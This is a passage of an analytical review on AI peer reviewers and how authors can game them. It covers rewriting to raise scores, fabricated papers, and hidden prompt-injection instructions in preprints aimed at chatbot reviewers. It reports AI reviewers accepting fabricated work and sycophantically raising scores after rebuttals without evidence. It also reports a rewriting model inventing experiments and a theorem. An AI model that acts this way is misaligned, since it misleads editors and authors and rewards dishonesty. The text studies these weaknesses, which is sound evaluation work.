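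None of the models showed a statistically significant preference between native and non-native writing. To check that the two versions differed enough for a model to notice, the researchers told the reviewers to give substantial weight to style, and GPT-5.5 then favoured the native version 6.8 times as often as the non-native one. This is good news for authors who write in a second language, although their real papers may contain mistakes that the non-native versions did not.

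### Rewarding confidence or punishing hedges?

Macharla Vasu and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers reward confident rhetoric, but their comparison with the original papers suggests that the models mostly give lower scores for hesitant writing. All six models scored the hesitant versions lower than the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma scored the confident versions significantly higher. In a follow-up test with three models, adding hedges to confident versions lowered all three models' scores, while removing boosters had a significant effect only on Claude's.

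The originals had only 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words, so they were much closer to the confident versions than to the hesitant ones. Machine-learning authors already write confidently, so most would gain little by sounding surer. A careful author who qualifies every claim could get a much worse review.

Hedging may not be only a matter of style. "Our method improves accuracy" and "our method may improve accuracy" are different claims, and a referee could reasonably trust the second less. On an automated check of factual consistency with the original, the hesitant versions scored 0.895 out of 1 and the confident ones 0.965. Removing the hedges and boosters raised the hesitant versions' score only to 0.935, so the rewriting may have changed slightly more than the tone.

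Even so, the confident versions received more favourable comments on methodology, theory and contribution as well as on presentation. The methods were identical, so the models apparently treated the authors' tone as evidence about the research.

### Paper laundering

An author can also have a model rewrite a paper. For *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann and colleagues gave a language model each of their 60 ICLR 2026 papers with an AI review of it, and asked for a version that would score higher. The model rewrote each paper once, for about 25 cents per paper, and nobody checked the results. The researchers call this paper laundering.

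They repeated the experiment in 24 conditions, combining four prompts, two rewriting models (GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4) and three reviewers (the same two models and Claude Sonnet 4.5). Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a 10-point scale, a statistically significant increase in nearly every condition. GPT-5.4 was the more effective rewriter.

This gain is modest for a single paper. Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores vary by about as much when it reviews the same paper repeatedly, so an author who laundered one paper might see no benefit. Across thousands of submissions, though, laundering would favour the authors who did it, particularly those with papers near the cutoff.

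Baumann and colleagues also found that the rewriting model added an average of 52.4 hedging words to a paper and removed 29.4, and added 33.5 words of emphasis and removed 23.0. They report these as increases of 78% and 45%, but the percentages compare the words added with the words removed. The net increase was about 23 hedging words and 10 words of emphasis per paper.

The papers gained hedges and scored higher, whereas hedges lowered scores in the other experiment. These results don't necessarily conflict, because 23 words is a much smaller change than the one Macharla Vasu and colleagues made, and the two teams may not have counted the same words. Either way, these small changes in vocabulary probably don't explain the higher scores.

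The researchers then read the changes in five papers that had gained at least a point. Most were stylistic, such as a more confident abstract, but one paper had acquired a section of experiments with invented accuracy figures, and another had a new theorem without a proof. Five papers are too few to show how common such additions were, but the 0.45 points do not measure the effect of style alone. Some of the increase may be a reasonable response to false information, such as an extra experiment that the reviewer took to be real.

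The laundered papers also became more alike. The average similarity in meaning and wording between different papers' abstracts and introductions rose from 0.497 to 0.529. Baumann and colleagues fear an "intellectual monoculture" in which authors converge on whatever the AI reviewer rewards. The experiment probably exaggerates this convergence, because two models from one company rewrote every paper and authors would use a wider range of tools. Papers can also sound alike while containing different ideas.

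*LLM-REVal* found gains of a similar size when a model revised rejected papers in response to AI reviews. The average score rose from 5.66 to 6.02 for 35 human-written papers and from 5.79 to 6.09 for 22 model-written papers. Some of this is luck, because rejected papers are more likely than average to have received an unusually harsh score, and a second review would tend to score them higher even if nothing had changed.

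### Keeping the evidence fixed

In a newer experiment, *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (Yang, Sha and colleagues, 2026) let an automated system change how a paper presented its work, but not its experiments, figures, equations, proofs or numbers, so the system could not invent results. The system requested AI reviews, revised the paper and repeated this for up to eight rounds, keeping the best version. The experiment used more than 500 recent preprints, so the reviewers were unlikely to have seen the papers in training.

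| Reviewer | Average score before | Average score after | Papers that gained at least a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.80 | 5.27 | 87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.18 | 5.42 | 79.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.12 | 6.03 | 58.4% |

The average gain was 1.21 points. Paper laundering added only 0.25 to 0.33 points on a subset of the papers, so most of the difference seems to come from the repeated feedback.

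Keeping the highest-scoring version from several rounds also favors versions that got lucky reviews. If chance gave each version's average score a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the highest-scoring of eight equally good versions would look about 0.4 points better than a typical one. Unless the final scores came from fresh reviews, some of the gain is due to chance. Chance can't explain all of it, because the revisions also raised scores from models other than the one used to develop them.

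Yang and colleagues found that AI reviewers were "easier to impress than to convince". A judge model compared the reviews before and after each round. The reviewer saw greater strengths in 86.1% of rounds but milder weaknesses in only 68.4%, and its criticism became harsher in 15.8% of the rounds in which the score rose. One paper tested its method on two datasets, which the reviewer initially considered too few for a leading conference. After the revision, the score rose from 3 to 6 and three of the six criticisms disappeared, although the paper still used two datasets.

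When a paper lacked important experiments, its score usually stopped rising at around 5.0 to 5.5, so the scores still depended partly on the evidence. The experiment covers only three models, all from 2025, and the effect was weakest for GPT-5-mini, which gave the highest scores to begin with.

### Doesn't clearer writing deserve a higher score?

One objection is that a well-written paper is a better paper. ICML asks its referees to rate presentation, and a reader who understands an argument better may rightly think more of it. Baumann and colleagues agree that AI can make a manuscript more readable, but reply that laundering involves no new experiments or human oversight, and aims to satisfy the reviewer's preferences rather than improve the substance. They add that authors are responsible for anything a model inserts, and that papers would become more uniform even if each became clearer.

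The reply's strongest point is about invented content, but that point applies only to careless authors. An author who checked the rewritten paper and removed the false experiment would have done nothing wrong and might still have a higher score. The point about uniformity applies to careful authors too, but uniformity harms the literature and doesn't make any single score wrong.

Yang and colleagues answer the objection better, because scores rose by over a point while the evidence stayed fixed. Ordinary sentence polishing was among the least effective changes. A clearer description of two datasets should raise the presentation score, but it shouldn't persuade a reviewer that two datasets are enough.

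None of these experiments included human referees, so they can't show that people would have resisted. There is some evidence that people respond to style too. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite three studies:

- Politzer-Ahles and colleagues (2020) found preliminary evidence that readers rate the same abstract lower when its English seems non-native.
- Saposnik and colleagues (2014) found that the journal *Stroke* gave lower priority scores to submissions from non-English-speaking countries and accepted fewer of them, even after adjusting for other differences.
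- Sayegh and colleagues (2024) found a modest link between writing style and recommendations in a simulated review.

On this evidence, human referees may be more biased against second-language English than the AI reviewers were. In the one direct comparison, Kousha and Thelwall (2026) found that in many fields a text's length and complexity were more closely related to ChatGPT's evaluations than to experts'. But they compared different papers, and longer papers may contain more research.

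A human control group would settle much of this. Researchers could have a model rewrite a set of papers, remove anything false, and randomly assign referees to the original or the rewritten version without telling them which they had. If the referees' scores rose as much as the AI reviewers' did, the gain would reflect clearer writing or a weakness that people share with the models. If only the AI scores rose, the preference would be specific to the models. Referees might also give the rewritten papers lower scores because they sound like a chatbot wrote them.

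Such a trial would need more than 60 papers. Judging by how much ICLR referees disagree about the same paper, it would need about 200, with one referee for each version, to have a good chance of detecting a rise of 0.45 points.

### Papers with nothing behind them

A dishonest author could have a model write the whole paper without doing any research. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 produce machine-learning papers with made-up data, figures and results. Three OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, reviewed them. The researchers first ran these reviewers on 200 real ICLR 2025 submissions and set the acceptance cutoff so that the share accepted came as close as possible to the conference's rate of 31.7%.

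At that cutoff, the reviewers accepted between 32% and 67% of the fabricated papers, depending on how GPT-5 had been told to present them. Even the lowest rate was about the same as the rate for real submissions. With a slightly lower cutoff, the highest rate was 82%.

The reviewers sometimes noticed a problem and recommended acceptance anyway. At least one of the three raised a concern about integrity in 31% to 52% of the papers. o3 raised such concerns far more often than the other two, but in roughly a quarter to a half of those cases it still gave the paper a score high enough for acceptance. The models' scores seem to have depended little on their written criticisms.

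Jiang and colleagues asked the reviewers to check for fabrication as part of the review. The share of papers with a warning rose from 57% to 86%, but the share accepted also rose, from 28% to 44%. Given 50 fabricated papers and 50 real ones, o3 flagged 82% of the fabricated papers and 45% of the real ones. The other two models did no better than guessing.

These are old models, and each read the paper once without tools, so a current system that can run code or search the literature might do better. The experiment also had no human referees. A referee who reads only the PDF can't see whether anyone ran the experiments, and if the invented numbers are consistent, the text may contain no sign of fabrication. Referees mostly trust that authors did the work, partly because inventing a paper used to take effort and can end a career. Asking for code and data, as PaperDoctor does, is a more direct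 way to check that the work exists than reading the paper.

### Rebuttals without evidence

Authors can also influence a reviewer when they reply to its criticisms. *When AI reviews science* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI reviewer received a confident rebuttal that disputed its criticisms but offered no new evidence. The reviewer raised the scores of 81% of the papers and lowered none. Scores rose as much for papers the conference had rejected as for those it had chosen for talks.

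Researchers call this tendency to agree with the user sycophancy. It is a serious weakness in a reviewer, because our student could get the model to withdraw a correct objection to her lemma by firmly denying it. A useful control would be to ask the model to score the paper again without any rebuttal, since some of the rise in score may come from the second request alone.

Human referees are harder to persuade. In the ICLR 2025 trial, about 31% of them changed a score during the rebuttal period, when authors could offer real arguments and new results. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) examined which replies accompany changes in score. Evasive or vague replies tended to leave the score unchanged. Clarifications backed by evidence were associated with increases, but so were bare statements of agreement or disagreement, so referees may sometimes yield to assertion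 too. The study can't separate the effect of a reply from the quality of the paper. The referee's first score and the other referees' scores, which authors don't control, were among the best predictors of a change.

### Famous universities

Affiliation could earn authors an undeserved score, though they usually can't choose it. *Prestige over merit* (2025) cites an audit in which language models evaluating economics papers favoured authors from elite institutions, well-known economists and men. Another audit, of machine-learning papers, found a consistent preference for highly ranked institutions.

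*Justice in Judgment* (2025) used 252 ICLR 2025 submissions, half accepted and half rejected. The researchers attached one invented author to each paper and varied the author's university, gender, seniority and publication record while keeping the text the same. The same paper might be attributed to an undergraduate or a senior professor, or to someone with 100 publications at leading venues or none. Macharla Vasu and colleagues, some of whom also worked on this study, summarise the result as bias based on affiliation, seniority and publication history.

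Alharbi found no such effect. Qwen's average score was 7.43 when the authors were anonymous, 7.44 when they came from prestigious universities and 7.38 when they came from obscure ones. Pixtral's scores were 7.11, 7.13 and 7.08.

The conflict may be smaller than it looks. Alharbi's two models gave almost the same score to every group of papers, including the clear rejects, so their scores had little room to vary with prestige. The obscure universities were also fictitious, and a model may treat an unknown name as neutral but give lower scores to papers from a real university that it associates with low prestige. *Justice in Judgment* also counted how often one version of a paper beat the other, which can reveal a small but consistent preference that would hardly change an average. The remaining difference may come from the choice of models.

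Alharbi and *Prestige over merit* both cite research showing that institutional prestige also influences human referees. Double-blind review is a partial remedy for both human and AI reviewers, because a conference can give an AI reviewer the anonymous version of a paper. The risk is greater at journals that show referees the authors' names, and when referees paste a named preprint into a chatbot.

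### Hidden instructions

Some authors have tried to manipulate AI reviewers directly. In July 2025, preprints were found to contain instructions for language models, hidden so that human readers would miss them. The instructions were meant to produce a favourable review if a referee gave the file to a chatbot. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) reports that papers at ICML 2025 also contained such instructions, and that several major venues have responded with stricter bans and detection measures.

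An instruction that asks for praise benefits the author whenever it works, even if the author defends it as a trap for referees who break the rules by using a chatbot. A trap only has to reveal that the referee used one, and the referee's misconduct doesn't make the resulting score any more deserved. Organisers who mark manuscripts to catch rule-breakers don't benefit from a higher score.

Baumann and colleagues write that most conferences forbid hidden instructions and desk-reject papers that contain them. In its 2026 call for papers, ICML allows authors to use language models in research and writing but strictly forbids this kind of manipulation. Such rules are easy to justify because hidden text has no legitimate purpose for a human reader.

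It is unclear how well the instructions work on current systems. Teo and colleagues added manipulative text to 50 rejected papers, most of them from ICLR 2025, and the effect varied between AI reviewers, with some scores barely changing. One system detected the text in eight of the 50 papers and usually flagged it as a serious ethical violation, though it sometimes described the text as left in by accident. The system did not necessarily follow the text in the other 42 papers, but the result hardly suggests that a conference could rely on it to report manipulation. In early 2026, ICML's marked manuscripts still left traces in chatbot-written reviews, although some referees said that newer models could avoid them.

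### Defences and their limits

Bans on hidden instructions do not cover confident wording or repeated rewriting, which are visible and allowed under current conference policies. Since a conference could hardly forbid authors to revise their introductions, it would have to make its reviewing system less sensitive to such changes.

Baumann and colleagues therefore want conferences to test systems against manipulation, including both hidden instructions and ordinary rewriting, before using them. Yang and colleagues similarly propose requiring that scores not rise systematically when only the presentation changes, and have built a benchmark that researchers can refresh with new preprints. Macharla Vasu and colleagues recommend checking the arguments in reviews as well as the scores.

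A system that gave every paper a 5.5 would pass these tests, because rewriting, rebuttals and prestige would not change its scores, but it would be useless for judging papers. Conferences would therefore also need to test whether scores fall when the research gets worse and the style stays the same, for example by planting an error or deleting an experiment.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that a paper with an integrity warning should not be accepted unless a senior referee overrides the warning. This would prevent concerns from being raised and then ignored, but with detectors like those in their experiment, it would overwhelm the senior referees. If 1% of ICML's 24,661 submissions in 2026 were fabricated, a detector with o3's error rates would flag about 200 of them, along with nearly 11,000 genuine papers, so fewer than 2% of the warnings would be justified. Jiang and colleagues say that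 a warning should only prompt further checks and that authors should be able to appeal.

Baumann and colleagues also ask conferences to publish the prompts and model versions they use, so that outsiders can check for bias. AAAI keeps its prompts secret, but this may offer limited protection, because the system that Yang and colleagues built needed only the reviews and never saw the reviewers' prompts. A conference would supply such reviews if it offered authors unlimited feedback before submission from the same system that later scored their papers.

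Another option is to ask the model for a review without a score. AAAI's reviews had none, so authors had no score to raise. But a rewritten paper may still get milder criticism and warmer praise, which could sway the committee members who read the review.

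## Should AI reviews replace, assist or stay out of human refereeing?

An inflated AI score can do more damage when an editor has no other review than when a referee has already written her own and can ignore the score. Some researchers would let AI reviews replace most human ones, while others would use them only to assist referees. Some would wait until AI reviewers pass certain tests, and others would keep them out whatever the tests show.

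### Replacing routine reviews

King and Worthington, who found Claude's reviews better than those of well-paid experts, discuss several changes that journals could make. According to Times Higher Education, the one they call "realistic" is for some journals to stop routinely using human reviews. The author would submit the paper with an AI review produced with the journal's official prompt and a response to that review. The editor would judge the submission, perhaps using another AI review from private prompts, and ask a human referee only if necessary.

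This could work well for authors. If the official prompt exposed our student's false lemma, she could fix the proof before an editor saw it. King told the magazine to imagine a review process that takes a week and a half. Nesseler (2026), in *AI-assisted reviews will result in ordinary, uncontroversial research*, is not enthusiastic about AI reviews but agrees that authors shouldn't have to wait six months for reports that their own AI could have written in seconds.

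Even with good reviews, the proposal depends on how well an editor can choose papers from dossiers, which King and Worthington's experiment didn't test. They also say they did not measure the collective consequences of switching to AI reviewing. An author could rerun the official prompt and revise the paper until the review was mild, and keeping the prompt private would only partly prevent this if it ran on a model with the same weaknesses. The editor might also be the only outsider to read the paper before publication, and would probably have to do some of the referees' work.

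King and Worthington write that AI tends towards conventional ideas, so AI reviews could push papers, and science as a whole, towards the same arguments and conclusions. King also asks whether OpenAI and Anthropic should be deciding what good science is. Musgrave describes a fear that a journal's prompt would lock in whatever standards were dominant in the field when somebody wrote it. Authors could read and criticise an official prompt, whereas they rarely learn exactly what standards a referee applies. But the prompt would affect every paper the journal reviews, while a referee's odd standards affect only a few. Jessica argues that even a tool that only tells referees which checks a paper passed will lead authors to produce more work that passes them, and to do less exploratory research or work on better theory.

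### Dividing the work

Lu and colleagues would have the model do the technical check and leave people to judge a paper's contribution, because correctness and exposition were the only GPT-4o scores that predicted publication in their finance study. They argue that a ban on AI reviews discards a useful check, and that a journal that relies on a model's overall score mixes useful and useless information.

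The organisers of AAAI-26 chose a similar arrangement. Their AI reviews included no scores, and participants saw them as "complementary rather than interchangeable" with human reviews, according to Biswas and colleagues.

Checking a paper's technical quality is hard to separate completely from judging its importance. A referee has to know the field to decide whether a missing experiment undermines the paper's claim or is a minor omission. Lu and colleagues also caution that their results don't show that a model can replace the technical part of a referee's report. And since someone must still read the paper to judge its importance, dividing the work this way may save less time than it seems to.

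Another option is to give referees the AI review only after they have written their own. Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) recommend this in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, after comparing AI and human reviews of 50 ICLR papers and 31 *Nature Communications* papers. GPT-5's reviews raised a median of 36 concerns, and the human reviews 11. GPT-5 covered 46% of the human concerns that another model had classed as essential, but only 12% of the minor ones. When the researchers adjusted for length, GPT-5 covered about as much as a single referee. They conclude that AI reviewers mainly offer breadth, so a referee could use the AI's comments as a list of points they may have missed.

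The planners of a new journal, *Alignment*, also intend to withhold AI reports until referees have submitted their own, according to *This is the Alignment journal development blog series*. They want to prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first opinion one reads. This protects the referee's independence but increases her workload, since she has 36 more points to consider after doing everything she does now.

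UC Davis' *Fighting Fire with Fire* supports AI assistance but recommends that journals use it openly, limit it to tasks they can validate, and give authors a right to respond. Human referees would remain responsible for the final judgement.

### Conditions before deployment

Baumann and colleagues argue in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* that today's AI systems should not produce paper reviews. They set two necessary conditions for automation. The system must preserve the diversity of expert opinion that peer review combines, and authors must not be able to raise their scores easily without improving the science. Current AI reviewers failed both conditions in their experiments. They also list three requirements for any AI system that a venue uses in peer review at scale:

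- The venue must test it against manipulation, including ordinary rewriting as well as hidden instructions.
- It must have proven accuracy and an acceptable rate of false alarms, which they say is as high as 35% in current error-detection tools.
- The venue must publish the prompts, the model versions and details of how it uses them.

In their view, even a system that met all of these would not justify full automation. Researchers would still have to decide who is accountable when an AI-assisted review fails and how much oversight to give up for efficiency. Access to capable models may also be unequal.

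They allow more AI use than their main claim suggests. They accept AI in peer review for tasks whose results people can check quickly, such as finding invented references, and they praise the trials at ICLR, NeurIPS and EMNLP. The diversity condition is mainly a reason not to replace whole panels, because adding one AI review to three human ones leaves the human opinions in place, provided that the referees write theirs first.

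### Would human refereeing pass?

| Condition or requirement | Human referees | AI reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Diverse reviews | Largely met, although overlap between reviews has risen at ICLR | Not met, since models repeat each other's criticisms much more often |
| Resistance to gaming | Not fully met, since some authors and referees have colluded | Not met, since rewriting alone raises scores |
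| Tests against manipulation | Not part of recruiting referees | Researchers have run several |
| Known accuracy and false alarms | Few measurements of either | Many tests of error detection, few of false alarms |
| Transparency | Referees are usually anonymous, and many journals keep their reports confidential | Possible, but AAAI keeps its prompts secret |

Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that human review is flawed and say they are not defending the status quo. They argue that AI reviewers share more of their errors than human referees do, and that a trick an author uses successfully on one human referee doesn't transfer to the others.

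The last claim is too strong. Lu and colleagues cite a field experiment in which referees received the same finance manuscript with different authors' names. When the only name shown was an unknown author's, 65% recommended rejection, compared with 23% when it was a Nobel laureate's. An author who recruits a famous co-author can therefore sway many referees at once. Double-blind review reduces this problem, but journals had to discover the problem and adopt the remedy. The comparison shows that Baumann and colleagues are asking AI reviewers to meet standards that nobody has applied to the current system, though it doesn't show that AI reviewers are ready.

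### Keeping AI out on principle

The *Journal of Clinical Investigation* (JCI) forbids referees and editors to use AI to assess manuscripts. In *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors at the JCI*, Jackson, Williams and colleagues (2026) say their first concern is confidentiality, because a referee who uploads an unpublished manuscript to a chatbot shares it with a company that may train on it. They mention recent disputes in which researchers suspected that Anthropic and OpenAI had benefited from work shared with their models. Both companies deny this.

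The JCI's editors also object to private or local models, because the manuscript might influence what the tool later produces for the referee's own research, and because the journal can't verify which tool a referee used. A referee's own memory poses a risk similar to the first, so the second reason is stronger. But it applies only to tools that referees choose themselves, and a journal could run an approved tool under its own contract. The JCI already does this to check images for duplication and manipulation, though its editors concede that this raises the same issues of trust.

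They say their most important reason may be that they want the referee's own opinion. If they wanted an AI review, they could produce one themselves. This is a good argument against a referee secretly submitting a chatbot's report, but it doesn't rule out a journal openly adding one.

Other opponents object to the idea of a machine as a peer. The Times Higher Education opinion piece *AI is not a peer, so it can't do peer review* describes refereeing as a conversation within a scientific community. A referee can be questioned and persuaded, while a model has no stake in whether a finding is true and can't be embarrassed by a mistake. The experiment with confident rebuttals partly supports this, because the AI reviewer gave way to authors who offered no evidence, which isn't really persuasion in the usual sense. But anonymous human referees also face little public embarrassment, and ICML allows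 authors only two short replies. Whether the referee is a human or an AI, the editor or area chair answers for the decision.

Opponents also worry about trust and referees' skills. Kim and colleagues cite research from other fields suggesting that AI assistance can reduce people's opportunities to develop expertise and critical thinking. Refereeing is part of a researcher's training, and 37% of the respondents who reported their position in their ICML survey were doctoral students. But the effects on referees' skills remain poorly understood, and some studies in other fields found that AI helped people learn.

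In a 2025 survey of 1,645 researchers by the publisher Frontiers, 57% said they would be unhappy if a referee used AI to write the report on their manuscript, and 42% said they would be unhappy if the referee used it only to augment the report. News Ghana's *Artificial Intelligence Reshapes Scientific Peer Review as Adoption Surges* also reports that 53% of reviewers in the survey used AI. Frontiers favours well-governed tools over bans, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the unhappiness.

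### What ICML's referees and chairs want

Kim and colleagues asked referees, area chairs and senior area chairs whether ICML should try fully automated, clearly labelled AI reviews alongside human ones. Of the 1,457 who answered:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Yes, as an optional service for authors | 31.7% |
| Yes, for all submissions | 22.2% |
| No | 29.9% |
| Unsure | 16.1% |

A majority therefore supported some kind of pilot, but fewer than a quarter chose AAAI's approach. This may partly explain why most of the ICLR 2025 referees surveyed earlier didn't support official AI reviews, since someone can welcome an optional trial without wanting every paper to get an AI review. Nobody asked the ICML respondents about replacing referees, so the survey doesn't show how many agree with King and Worthington.

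At least 93% of referees who had used AI, of referees who hadn't, and of area chairs would let referees use AI for at least one activity. They mostly favoured using it to edit the referee's text, understand the paper and review related work. Support was much lower for drafting reviews or assessing originality and significance, and as many as 28% of one group would not let a model assess any aspect of a paper.

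Fewer people object on principle. Of the 609 referees who explained why they had not used AI, 11.8% wrote that peer review is inherently a human task, as did 22.0% of 82 area chairs. Together they are about 90 people, or 6% of all respondents. The true share is probably higher, because the question didn't prompt them to give this reason. Many more said they were following the conference's policy, and about a fifth said they distrusted the models.

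The respondents made up only about 7% of the conference's committee, and the most engaged referees were probably more likely to answer.

### The rules in late 2026

Most high-impact journals now have a rule on referees' use of AI, according to a survey of 802 journals that Lu and colleagues cite. Fichtl and colleagues examined the rules at 63 AI conferences and 48 leading medical journals in May 2026 and found that the medical journals were much stricter. Of the journals, 28 prohibited referees from using AI and 18 allowed some use, usually on the condition that the referee didn't upload the manuscript. Of the conferences, 13 prohibited it, 32 allowed some use and 17 had no policy. Only one venue in each group, the AAAI conference and the journal *IEEE Transactions on Medical Imaging*, actively used AI reviewing.

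The table combines the rules that Lu and colleagues collected on 30 September with those described by Kim and colleagues and Jackson and colleagues.

| Rule | Examples | Position it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Referees may not use AI | *Contemporary Accounting Research*, the JCI, the computer-vision conference CVPR | Stay out |
| Referees may improve their wording but not upload the manuscript | Elsevier's *Journal of Financial Economics*, *The Accounting Review*, conferences of the computing society ACM | Stay out of the assessment |
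| Referees may use AI if they check the output or disclose the use | *Journal of Finance*, ICLR 2026 | Assist the referee |
| The venue runs its own AI check | AAAI, TMLR, *Econometrica* | Assist, with the venue in control |

*Econometrica* uses a tool to check conditionally accepted papers for technical and expository problems, while referees must form their own evaluation. This resembles the division of labour that Lu and colleagues recommend. None of these venues has adopted King and Worthington's dossier.

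Publishers' rules also vary. In May 2024, Taylor & Francis and Sage said that they prohibited referees from using AI (Quach, 2024, *Researchers warned against using AI to peer review academic papers*). The Directory of Open Access Journals recommends that referees not write reports with generative AI, according to a presentation from the library organisation EIFL. Frontiers is more permissive. Its guide *High-impact AI in editorial review and decision making* supplies prompts for checking a manuscript's consistency, but requires referees to use approved tools and make their own judgements.

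Funders face the same question with grant applications. The US National Institutes of Health took the strictest position in June 2023, when it barred its grant reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques, citing confidentiality.

Many of these rules allow referees to use a model where it contributes least but not for the tasks it may do best. A referee for the *Journal of Financial Economics* may use a chatbot to improve her English but not to check the manuscript's statistics, because the chatbot would have to read part of the manuscript. Lu and colleagues suggest that journals run this check themselves or that authors run it before submission, since authors are the only party no rule restricts. Bans are also hard to enforce, as ICML found.

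### Disagreements about facts and values

Some of these disputes are about facts. King and Worthington think AI reviews are already better than the best human ones, while many ICML referees who avoided AI consider its criticism generic and unreliable. Baumann and colleagues expect human referees' errors to cancel out more than AI errors do, but nobody knows how much of the human error is shared between referees. Supporters of AI assistance assume that referees will stay independent if they write their own reviews first. Some ICML respondents doubt that referees will keep to such limits and call any permitted use a "slippery slope".

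Other disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. An editor who sees refereeing mainly as a way to find errors and choose papers may accept a machine that does this well. A researcher who sees it as a conversation among peers, or as training for young scientists, loses something even if the machine's reviews are better. People also disagree about how much delay to accept to protect unconventional work, and about whether companies, editors or research communities should set the standards. Baumann and colleagues want evidence that AI reviewers work well before venues deploy them, but someone more troubled by half-year waits might put the burden of proof on the current system.

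Whether a model can judge a paper's importance depends partly on how importance is defined. Lu and colleagues treat importance as what a field run by people will value, and measure it by what editors publish. By that definition, a model that disagrees with the editors is wrong, even if the papers it prefers turn out to be the most influential twenty years later. Someone who defines importance by eventual influence would say that the editors were wrong in that case.
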